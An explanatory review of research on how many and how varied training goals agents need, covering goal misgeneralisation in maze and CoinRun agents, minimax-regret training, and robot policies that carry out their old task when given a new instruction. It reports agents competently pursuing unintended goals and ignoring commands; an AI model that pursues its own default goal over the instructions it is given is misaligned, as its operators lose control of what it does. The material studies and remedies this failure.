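# How many and how varied training goals an agent needs before it pursues new ones

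## What it means to give an agent a goal, and how a new goal can fail

A goal-conditioned agent is a learning system that receives its goal as an input, along with its observations of its surroundings. The goal can be a map coordinate, a picture of the desired result, a logical formula or an English sentence, and one trained network has to act on whichever goal it gets. People build such agents partly because they hope to give them tasks they weren't trained to do. How often that works depends in part on how many goals the agent practised in training and how much those goals differed.

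Many of these agents are trained with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state s of its surroundings, takes an action a, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy π is its rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. Training changes the policy to raise that total. Ordinarily there is one reward function and so one job, and the agent isn't told what the job is.

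### The goal as an input

The goal-conditioned version replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one per goal. Here r_g(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s when the goal is g. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact code that represents it, paired with a function that measures progress towards it. In the simplest case, that function returns 1 when the state is within a set distance of a target and 0 otherwise.

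The policy becomes π(a | s, g) and the value V(s, g), so both can differ between goals in the same state. Suppose an agent stands one step from a red door and three steps from a blue one, walks straight to whichever door it is told to reach, and earns 1 on arrival. If each step after the first multiplies the reward by 0.9, then V(s, red) is 1 and V(s, blue) is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Networks that estimate such values for any goal are called universal value function approximators.

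*Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) gives a convenient way to picture the goal, g, as a part of the state that stays fixed for the whole episode. The learning algorithm therefore treats g like any other part of the state. A network tends to rely on g where doing so raises the training score, and the formalism guarantees nothing beyond that. The same holds in imitation learning, where the network copies recorded demonstrations and g is the instruction that went with each one.

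### Goal misgeneralisation and the proposed remedy

An agent with a single reward function must learn from experience what earns the reward, and it can settle on the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalised this as goal-directed behaviour that earns low reward in the new environment. They count behaviour as goal-directed if the agent's path is more probable under a model of agents that optimise some reward than under a model of policies that optimise nothing. One of their agents trained on video-game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it kept running there after the coin was moved.

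*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still steered skilfully around obstacles, but it kept incurring penalties even though it could observe them. The reward function was correct throughout, but following the bot had earned much the same reward in training as visiting the spheres in the right order, so the agent could have learned either goal.

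If an agent has to guess its goal, telling it the goal seems like the solution. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) reached the same idea through a practical problem in driving. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, they pointed out that a camera image at an intersection does not show whether the car should turn left, turn right or go straight. A network that copies human drivers from images alone chooses arbitrarily there, and the passenger cannot influence it. So they added a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", as an input during both training and testing.

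Giving an agent its goal as an input works only if the agent uses that input, and an agent that pursues new goals must use it even for goals it has never seen. Codevilla and colleagues warned that a network given the command as just another input "is not forced to take the commands into account". They instead gave each command its own branch of the network and used the command to select the branch. This design ensures that the command affects what the network does, but it rules out new commands, because they have no branch. If the command is an open-ended input such as a sentence, the network can accept commands it was never trained on, but it can also ignore them.

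A goal input may also cover only part of what the designers want. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, built a simple environment in which the input could specify some goals and not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no reason the researchers could find. They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment acted as a goal input that nobody had designed.

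### Three outcomes on a held-out goal

Suppose an agent has trained on some goals and now receives a held-out goal, one its trainers kept back for the test. Faithful pursuit means it acts towards the commanded goal, whether or not it gets there. Default-goal collapse means it competently pursues a familiar training goal instead. Incapacity means it fails at the commanded goal without pursuing any other recognisable goal, for example by circling, freezing or sliding along a wall.

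Suppose two agents have often practised going to a red object but never to a blue one. Researchers run 100 trials with each agent, putting it in a room with both objects and telling it "go to blue". Both agents reach blue in 40 trials. Agent A goes to red in 45 trials and reaches neither object in 15, while Agent B goes to red in 10 and reaches neither in 50. The agents succeed equally often, but three quarters of A's failures are trips to red, compared with one sixth of B's. The gap between 45 and 10 trips is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

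The two agents need different fixes. A can evidently cross a room to an object but doesn't attend to the command, while B may need better navigation or vision. Giving A the fix meant for B could make its behavior worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about agents that plan with a model of the world. A better model of how the world responds to actions should reduce incompetent failures, but if the agent's estimate of what is rewarding is skewed, the better model also lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

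B's ten trips to red need a separate check, since an agent that wanders will sometimes reach red by accident. Counting B's trips to a third object that was never a goal, say a green one, would show how often such accidents happen. If B ends up at green about as often as at red, then it isn't drawn to red in particular.

The 40 successes are also only a lower bound on faithful pursuit, because an agent can head for blue and fail to arrive. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, therefore score a committed approach separately from a finished task, both for the object now commanded and for the scene's original target. They tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and a written instruction to motor actions, on LIBERO-Object, a set of ten simulated scenes, each paired with one target object. When told to fetch a different object in the same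 scene, π0.5 headed for the original one in 86.5% of trials and finished the original task in 69.5%. In the remaining 17% of trials, it approached the original object but did not finish the task, which a scorer who counted only finished tasks would have attributed to incapacity.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a similar test with the same model and scenes but very different results. π0.5 completed the commanded task in 28% of trials, the scene's own task in 30% and neither in 42%. The two teams may have used differently fine-tuned copies or swapped the instructions differently. Either way, knowing that the model is π0.5 isn't enough to predict how often it will collapse. The 42% is also hard to interpret because it includes both failed attempts at either object and aimless movement.

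An agent's behavior is simpler to record in a maze. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, place an agent in a maze with two objects and note which one it reaches first, or that it reaches neither within 200 steps. Commanding something impossible can also expose a fallback. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026), a robot policy received instructions that named objects absent from the scene, so it could not do what was commanded, but it still completed some other task in 63.5% of episodes.

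Some trials will be hard to classify. *DeRail* (2026), a study of robots whose instructions change in the middle of a task, treats finishing the wrong task and drifting part of the way towards it as the same kind of failure. A robot that drifts towards the old object and stalls halfway falls between collapse and incapacity, so the count of each depends on where the scorer sets the boundary.

Default-goal collapse is close to goal misgeneralisation, but the term describes only the agent's behaviour, not its cause. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is capable of the intended goal, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it succeed, whereas Langosco and colleagues do not require this. If agent A cannot tell blue from the grey of the wall, and goes to red because red is the only object it can make out, its behaviour is goal misgeneralisation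 under Langosco and colleagues' definition but a failure of capability under the stricter one. Someone who only watches the trials cannot tell whether the agent lacks the capability or has the wrong goal.

### Three kinds of breadth

Training on more goals can mean several things. Goal count is the number of distinct goals in training. A courier who has delivered to 300 addresses has a higher count than one who has delivered to 12. Goal spread is how far apart the training goals are and how much of the space of possible goals they cover. A courier who works all over the city has a wider spread than one who works in a single tower block. Goal ambiguity is how uncertain the goal remains to someone who sees the scene but not the command. A courier who carries plain boxes and hears each address over the radio faces high ambiguity. If every box has its address printed on it, there is no ambiguity,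 and the courier can ignore the radio and still deliver every box correctly.

Each of these can be high while another is low:

| The courier's training | Count | Spread | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 flats in one tower block, plain boxes | high | low | high |
| 12 addresses, one in each district, printed on the boxes | low | high | none |
| 300 addresses all over the city, printed on the boxes | high | high | none |
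| 2 neighbouring doors, equally likely, plain boxes | low | low | as high as two goals allow |

The courier with 300 printed addresses looks like the best trained of the four if we judge by the number and spread of the addresses, but may never have learned to listen to the radio.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, give ambiguity an exact form. Write v for what a robot sees, ℓ for its instruction and a for its action. The ambiguity is the conditional entropy H(ℓ | v), the average uncertainty about the instruction, in bits, that remains after seeing the scene. With n possible goals it cannot exceed log₂ n, which is 1 bit for two doors and about 8.2 bits for 300 flats. It limits how much the instruction can matter in the training data:

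I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side measures how much actions depend on the instruction beyond what the scene already explains. When the scene fully determines the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, so the left-hand side is also zero, and a policy can fit the data perfectly without reading the instruction.

Lian and colleagues trained a policy on images alone, without instructions, using all four task sets of the LIBERO benchmark. In the three sets where each scene goes with one task, it succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of trials. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten goals share a single scene, it succeeded in 9.8%, about the rate expected from picking a goal at random, while a policy that received the instructions succeeded in 97.4%. LIBERO-Object also has ten goals, but its scenes leave far less ambiguity about which one is meant. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual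 Representations* (2026) reports that removing the instruction raised success by about 2.7 points on another benchmark where the scene identifies the task.

The inequality describes training data, but a network may learn more or less than its data require. A policy may therefore follow its instructions even when low ambiguity would let it ignore them. Xie and Alanwar gave a robot policy called OpenVLA-OFT the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. It carried out the new instruction in 97% of trials on LIBERO-Goal and in 0 to 1% on LIBERO-Object, as expected from their ambiguity. Then they tried to remove the ambiguity from LIBERO-Goal by adding a coloured square that identified the task to the corner of every training image. The resulting policy still followed 92% of conflicting instructions, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. Their explanation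 is that the part of the network that handles instructions had been trained beforehand and already fitted the data, so the network never learned to use the square.

### A new goal or a new world

Colas and colleagues formally distinguish multi-goal problems, which differ from one another only in their reward functions, from multi-task problems, which may differ in anything, including how the world responds to actions. For example, a cook who makes an unfamiliar dish in her own kitchen has a new goal in a known world, while making her usual omelette in a stranger's kitchen changes the world but not the goal.

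A large number of goals can obscure the difference between a new goal and a new world. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained on 512 goals in Craftax, a game that generates a new world for every episode. The goals range from collecting one piece of wood to reaching the fifth dungeon level, and the agents face only goals they trained on. The network at the centre of the method has a separate set of outputs for each goal, so it would have none for a 513th. The sphere-visiting agent and the coin-seeking agent also faced changed worlds, the first with a new partner and the second with a moved coin, while the intended goal stayed the same.

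When an experiment changes both the goal and the world, either change could explain a failure. Suppose an agent fails at "go to blue" in a room it has never seen. An easy control is to tell it "go to red", a goal it was trained on, in the same room. If it reaches red, it can handle the room, and the problem is the new goal.

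## Maze agents trained on one goal, and how much variation removes a default

An agent without a goal input still pursues something when its surroundings change, and that is its default goal. Defaults are easiest to study in agents trained on a single goal, because no command affects what the agent pursues. These agents also simplify the question of quantity to how many exceptions an agent must see before it learns the intended goal instead of a habit that fits nearly all of its training.

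### A choice between two objects

Brown and Young trained 298 agents in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. Each maze contained a goal object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring), so there were 12 possible goals. The agent saw the maze as an image, earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. Twelve agents trained on one object each. Brown and Young then trained copies of these twelve on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. The remaining 190 came from similar schedules in which the maze could also contain a distractor, an object that earned nothing. No agent trained on more than two goals, and those with two trained on them one after the other.

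For the two-object test, the researchers ran 100 episodes with each pair and counted which object the agent reached first, if either. They added a colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that no training goal had, which brought the total to 24 objects and 276 pairs.

They then summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Every object gets a score V, and the predicted chance that the agent picks A over B is

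P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

For example, a lead of 200 points means that the agent should pick A about 76% of the time. "Reaching nothing" counts as another object with its score fixed at zero, so the agent tends to leave alone any object with a negative score.

To check the scores, Brown and Young held out a quarter of the pairs, fitted the scores to the rest, and predicted which object in each held-out pair the agent would reach more often. Excluding near-ties, they were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in training required this consistency, and an agent could have picked A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores could fit. So these agents' default is closer to a ranking of everything they might meet than to a single target.

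### What shapes the ranking

On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses attracted them most, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. But the balance between shape and colour depended on the training object. The agent trained on a red cross went for crosses much more than for red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond went for red things and only weakly for diamonds.

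Early goals persisted through later training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and blocked the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Swapping the order of the two goals could therefore change the final ranking of preferences considerably, but only if the goals shared a feature.

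Most agents ignored most objects, but agents whose training goals covered three or four distinct features pursued more objects than those whose goals covered two. Longer training may explain some of the difference, since an agent needed two stages of training to meet more than two features. The test gave the agents no commands, so it could not measure whether a wider range of goals also made them more obedient.

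The preference for shape may not hold elsewhere. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. When agents trained on a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most went for the gem, which looks like a preference for colour. When the line was green instead of red, many went for the line. The researchers traced this mainly to the network receiving images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both the red and green channels, and the one an agent came to rely on varied with the random seed, the number that sets its initial weights and its training levels. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with only one seed, so their averages over many agents are more reliable than any single agent's ranking, which might change if they retrained it.

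Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured how often an agent reached an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object in about 20% of episodes, so they treated an 80% choice rate as a complete preference. Brown and Young's counts of which object an agent reached first include such accidents.

### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's ranking from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. It works as follows:

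1. All ten numbers start at −0.372, a slight tendency to pursue nothing.
2. A fixed table, the saliency matrix, converts them into a value for each feature. The table sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature spills over to others. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
3. The chance of choosing object a over object b is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
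4. To simulate training, the method adjusts the ten numbers in 100 small steps, each of which makes reaching the goal more likely. A bonus for randomness stops the goal's value from growing forever. With the fitted bonus it levels off at about 1.43, which corresponds to reaching the goal 81% of the time.
5. A second training stage repeats step 4 from wherever the first stage ended.

The researchers adjusted the table, the bonus and the starting value, 57 constants in all, until the predicted choices matched the observed ones as closely as possible. All 298 agents share the same constants.

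The fitted constants reproduce both persistence and blocking. The values below assume, for simplicity, that every feature starts at zero and that each stage runs until the goal's value levels off:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In the first row, red and cross add up to the full 1.43, and cross accounts for two thirds of it because it is the more salient feature. In the third row, the agent begins its second stage with the red cross already worth 0.60 (0.80 for red, minus 0.20 for cross). That leaves only 0.83 to learn, a third of which goes to red, so cross ends up with much less than it would have gained alone. Diamond keeps nearly all its value because the second stage gives the agent almost no reason to unlearn it. Brown and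 Young note that this resembles a classic model of animal conditioning, in which an animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the food.

The model predicted choices well, with an average error (the divergence between predicted and observed choices) of 0.151. Treating all outcomes as equally likely gave 0.368, and fitting a separate score for every agent and object, the best that any scoring of this type can do, gave 0.092. When its constants were fitted only to agents trained on one goal, the model still predicted the two-stage agents' choices far better than chance (0.185 against 0.378). A version that left out the first stage did clearly worse, at 0.204. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, at 0.153, so order explains only a small part of the variation. All of these results come from one network design and one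 learning algorithm.

### CoinRun and the share of exceptions

Brown and Young's experiments did not vary how often training contradicted a habit. Researchers had done that earlier in CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left and the coin, which is the only reward, lies at the far right, so an agent that learns to "go right" earns exactly as much as one that learns to "get the coin".

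Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it kept running right after they moved the coin. They first reported this in an earlier version of their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so counting coins would have hidden this default. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in a replication, their agent earned almost the same reward as before. In *CoinRun* (2023), another team's trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that made random rightward moves got it in 55.50%.

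The exact default is also hard to identify. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going in all 114 cases in which it got that far, which fits a default of "move right". But the network's value estimate, V(s), was highest just before the wall, which fits "reach the wall" instead.

To find out how much variation would remove the default, the team trained more agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time. They then tested every agent with the coin always in a random place, and counted separately how often agents ran to the end without the coin and how often they died or got stuck. Agents ran to the end without the coin less often as the share of random coins in training rose. In a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post about the experiments, adamShimi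 noted from the chart that 2% was enough to cut this failure to about a third. With 100,000 levels, 2% would be roughly 2,000 levels with a randomly placed coin.

The same reader noticed that deaths and stalls became more common, and suggested that these agents may have learned that going right was not enough but were not yet competent at anything more complicated. If so, some of the drop in default-seeking came from agents failing more often rather than pursuing the coin more often.

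Shah and colleagues instead varied how widely the coins were spread. They placed coins at random between a chosen starting point and the end of the level, at intervals of 10% of its length. An agent trained with coins only at 80%, 90% and 100% of the level's length learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. They averaged results over 10 seeds, with 1,000 test episodes each. The training coins covered only the last fifth of the level, but about two thirds of them lay short of the end. In the earlier experiment, coins were rarely placed away from the end, but those exceptions were scattered across the whole level. Both kinds of variation worked, but neither team varied both, so it is unclear how far one can replace the other.

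### Finding the exceptions automatically

In CoinRun, the researchers knew that the coin's position mattered. Shah and colleagues warn that the hard part in practice is anticipating which features of training will later change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find exceptions to a default without knowing the default in advance.

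Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the default perfectly there and still do badly on the intended goal. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and suppose that an agent's total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the default loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some small distance ε of the best possible average reward. If α ≤ ε, an agent that has learned only the default is also within that distance, so training could produce it. They proved that this can happen, but not that it must.

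Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mix. The alternative is based on regret, the gap between the best achievable reward in a level θ and what the policy π gets there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

In minimax regret training, an adversary, which is a separate part of the training program, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to make that highest regret as small as possible. If a mouse always runs to the corner where the cheese usually is, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary supplies more of those levels. A perfect agent that can see the whole level has zero regret everywhere, so an agent within ε of that scores at most ε below the best possible on any level or new mix of levels.

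The team tested both kinds of training on three maze tasks, with α ranging from 0.001% to 10%:

| Task | Usual levels | Exceptions | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

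Below these shares, the agents trained on random levels kept their skills. They still did well in the usual levels, and in the exceptions they scored highly on the default goal. The strongest regret-based method avoided the default in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. It stored high-regret levels, edited them to make similar ones, and used a solver to calculate the best possible reward in each.

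Most real tasks have no such solver. Without one, the program had to estimate the best possible reward in each level from the highest reward the agent had achieved there. In Keys and Chests, agents seldom reached a high reward when chests were rare, so their regret was underestimated, and the method that edited levels did worse than random training. If the training mix contained no exceptions at all, the adversary could amplify them only if its edits first created some. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the exceptions, which are the cases designers are most likely to have overlooked.

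Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can also stall when some levels have regret that no policy can remove, for instance because the agent cannot see everything it needs to. The adversary keeps choosing those levels even if the agent could still improve on others. Their refined objective lets the agent continue learning on the other levels.

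### When the agent is told its goal

The argument about α extends to agents that receive a command, if we count the command as part of the level. An exception is then an episode in which the commanded goal differs from the one the scene suggests. If only 1% of training episodes are exceptions, an agent that ignores its commands loses at most 1% of the achievable reward, so training that stops within 1% of the optimum can leave this behavior uncorrected. Regret-based training would give the agent more of the commands it fails to follow.

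The minimax guarantee, however, covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. It does not cover held-out goals, because any goal the adversary was allowed to use would be a training goal.

Brown and Young's choice test would also need to change for agents that receive commands. Their agents receive none, so neither object in a test maze is the correct one. Researchers could repeat the test under each command and see how the ranking of objects changes. A faithful agent would always rank the commanded object first, and any preference that stayed the same under all commands would be its default. The latent model cannot represent a ranking that changes with the command, because it gives each object one fixed value after training. Persistence could still matter, since an agent that learns a single goal first and commands later may keep some attraction to the first goal. This is one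 possible reason some instruction-following robots head for a scene's usual object.

The percentages are unlikely to transfer to agents that follow commands. In CoinRun, the agent could learn the same thing from every exception, that the coin matters wherever it is, so 2,000 exceptions could reinforce one another. But an agent that learns to obey "go to red" where it would normally go to blue may learn nothing about "go to green", unless the network has learned something the two commands have in common.

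## Robot policies that do the old task when told to do a new one

Researchers can measure default-goal collapse most clearly in robots that follow written instructions. They can leave a scene exactly as it was in training, change only the instruction, and record which task the robot carries out. Unlike the maze choice test, this test has a correct object, which the instruction determines.

Most of these robots run on vision-language-action models. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text to answer questions about images, and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations until it can output motor commands. They hope the robot will use the original network's knowledge of words and objects to follow instructions for tasks that nobody demonstrated.

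The usual test is LIBERO, in which a simulated arm handles household objects. Its standard version has four suites of ten tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm always moves a bowl, but the bowl starts in a different place in each task. In LIBERO-Object, the item to fetch changes. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start from the same scene, and in LIBERO-Long, each task combines two steps. Developers train on demonstrations of all 40 tasks and test on the same 40, so the best models' success rate of about 97% doesn't measure how well they pursue new goals.

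### New instructions in familiar scenes

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO's existing scenes. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"), has four suites. In CF-Spatial (15 tasks), the targets are objects that were only background in training, and in CF-Object (10), the target is something other than the scene's usual one. CF-Long (10) has longer tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD (15) uses objects that never appeared in the LIBERO demonstrations. Each model attempted every task 50 times.

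The team measured two things. The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the right object, and the success rate is the share in which the robot finishes the task. Each rate has a "faithful" version, for the commanded task, and a "biased" version, for the task that went with the scene in training. These are the averages over the four suites:

| Model | Touched commanded object | Touched old object | Finished commanded task | Finished old task |
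|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

Most of these failures are default-goal collapse, but some are due to incapacity, since π0.5 finished the commanded task less than half as often as it began by touching the right object. Some of the goals were new only in the scene where they were given. Jiang and colleagues note that every movable object in LIBERO-Object also appears in its training set, yet π0.5 finished only 5.8% of the CF-Object tasks. X-VLA was an exception on CF-Long, finishing the commanded task in 47.6% of trials and the old one in 9.1%.

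Jiang and colleagues tested four models in LIBERO-Object scenes with six objects each. In about 98% of trials or more, the arm headed for either the commanded object or the old target. It almost never went to any of the other four objects, so accidental wandering cannot explain why it went to the old one. Two of the models were world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will look next, and they reverted to the old task at least as often as π0.5. On real robots, when told to pick up a different object, π0.5 picked up the old one in 74.2% of trials and the right one in 5.8%.

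### Taking away the instruction or the old object

If the scene determines what the robot does, removing the instruction should make little difference. Fang and colleagues ran the ordinary LIBERO tasks with a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials and π0.5 in 51.7%, although neither got much above 10% on LIBERO-Goal. They also mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials. Without an instruction, it still mostly grasped at the object from training.

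π0 complicates this picture. It succeeded in only 18.5% of trials without an instruction, so it evidently needs one, but under new instructions it still finished the old task in 45.0% of trials. A model can therefore depend on having an instruction without doing what the instruction asks. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in π0.5 on LIBERO-Object. When they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, but when they replaced only the names of the objects with random nouns, it stayed at 96.6%. They could also train a simple classifier to read the commanded object from the network's internal state, even though the arm usually went elsewhere.

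In the second diagnostic, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the table in the CF-Spatial scenes and left the new instructions unchanged. Average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%, and the share of trials in which the gripper touched the commanded object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it could do many of these tasks and had failed at them because the old object was there. OpenVLA-OFT reached only 14.4%, which leaves most of its failures unexplained. Removing an object also reduces clutter, and a control that removed a different object would show how much that matters.

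### How the number of tasks can grow without adding ambiguity

Lian and colleagues explain the collapse with Bayes' rule. As before, v is what the robot sees, ℓ its instruction and a its action. The policy that best fits the demonstrations is

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The first factor is how common the action is in this scene, whatever the instruction. The fraction is how many times more probable the instruction makes that action. If a scene with a cabinet always comes with "open the cabinet", the probability of that instruction is 1 whether or not we know the action. The fraction is then 1/1, and the best policy is p(a | v), which doesn't depend on the instruction. If ten equally common tasks share a scene and each needs a different action, the fraction for the right action is 1 ÷ 1/10 = 10, so the instruction makes that action ten times as probable.

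In the bound from the first section, I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v), the term H(ℓ | v) measures how ambiguous the task is once the scene is known. It is 0 bits when each scene has one task, and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits when one scene has ten equally likely tasks. Adding a thousand tasks, each in its own new scene, therefore leaves the ambiguity at zero. This fits the earlier results for the image-only policy, which did no better than guessing on LIBERO-Goal but did well on the other three suites.

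*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates an ambiguity of 0.88 bits for all of LIBERO. LIBERO-Goal contributes 0.83 of those bits, because it has a quarter of the tasks and each has an ambiguity of 3.32 bits. The calculation counts tasks rather than sentences, which matters if developers reword their instructions, as *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) proposes. Five equally common wordings of a scene's only task would raise H(ℓ | v) to 2.3 bits, but the left-hand side of the bound would stay at zero because all five call for the same action.

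The problem also appears outside LIBERO. On RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, Lian and colleagues found that a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.7% of trials, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The first error is more than 50% higher, so the instructions evidently helped there, although Lian and colleagues call the two errors comparable.

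When the training scenes leave no ambiguity about the task, a model can ignore its instructions, but whether it does also depends on the model. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl. SmolVLA, a small model, took no shortcuts, while versions of it built on other vision-language models often did. A version whose action module started from random weights also took none, but it was less successful, and a low shortcut rate can reflect a lack of ability. SmolVLA did not resist shortcuts on other data. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it went back to where the old target stood when they changed the instruction in LIBERO-Object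 scenes.

### Making the instruction count for more

Fang and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the trained model unchanged. Their counterfactual action guidance computes two actions at each step, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

a_guided = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the gripper would move 10 cm left, towards the old object, without an instruction, and only 4 cm left with one. The instruction shifts the movement 6 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the setting for π0.5, the shift grows to 9 cm and the gripper moves 1 cm left. With ω = 3, the setting for OpenVLA-OFT, the shift grows to 18 cm and the gripper moves 8 cm right. If the instruction makes no difference to the action, the shift is zero and no value of ω will help.

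The action without an instruction can come from the same model given a blank instruction, or from a second model trained on images alone. The first version raised π0.5's success rate on commanded tasks in LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 16.8%, and the second raised it to 21.7%. The second version also cut completions of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, a much larger change. But the gripper still touched the old object in 52.2% of trials, down from 65.6%. So in many trials the robot went to the old object but failed to finish the old task, which lowers the biased success score without making the robot better at following instructions.

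Guidance cannot give the model a skill it lacks, and Fang and colleagues found that the arm becomes inaccurate when ω is too large. Running the two computations also takes about 1.6 times as long as running one. When Zhang and colleagues retested the first version, π0.5's success rate on three of the LIBERO-CF suites rose from 12.3% to 17.9%, but its success rate on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 87.7%.

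Lian and colleagues change the training instead. Their method, LangForce, aims to raise the log-likelihood ratio

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

This is how much easier it is to guess the instruction from the scene and the action than from the scene alone. With two equally likely tasks and an action that identifies the right one, it is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. With one task per scene, it is zero whatever the robot does, so in principle the method cannot help in the scenes that cause the problem. Some improvement is possible in practice because a network is never completely certain of the instruction.

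To estimate these quantities, the model has 64 extra tokens, called latent action queries, which pass information to the part that moves the arm. A token can draw only on what comes before it in the input, so queries placed before the instruction use the image alone, while queries placed after it use both. The model is trained to copy the demonstrations using either set of queries, with a bonus when the image-only queries make the instruction easier to predict. At run time the robot uses only the queries placed after the instruction, so the method doesn't slow it down.

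LangForce's bonus departs from the derivation. Queries computed from the image can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks, so LangForce's gains don't directly confirm the theory behind it. The success rate rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulator for models trained on real robot recordings, and the queries alone accounted for about two points of that gain. The rate also rose from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO-Goal and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa.

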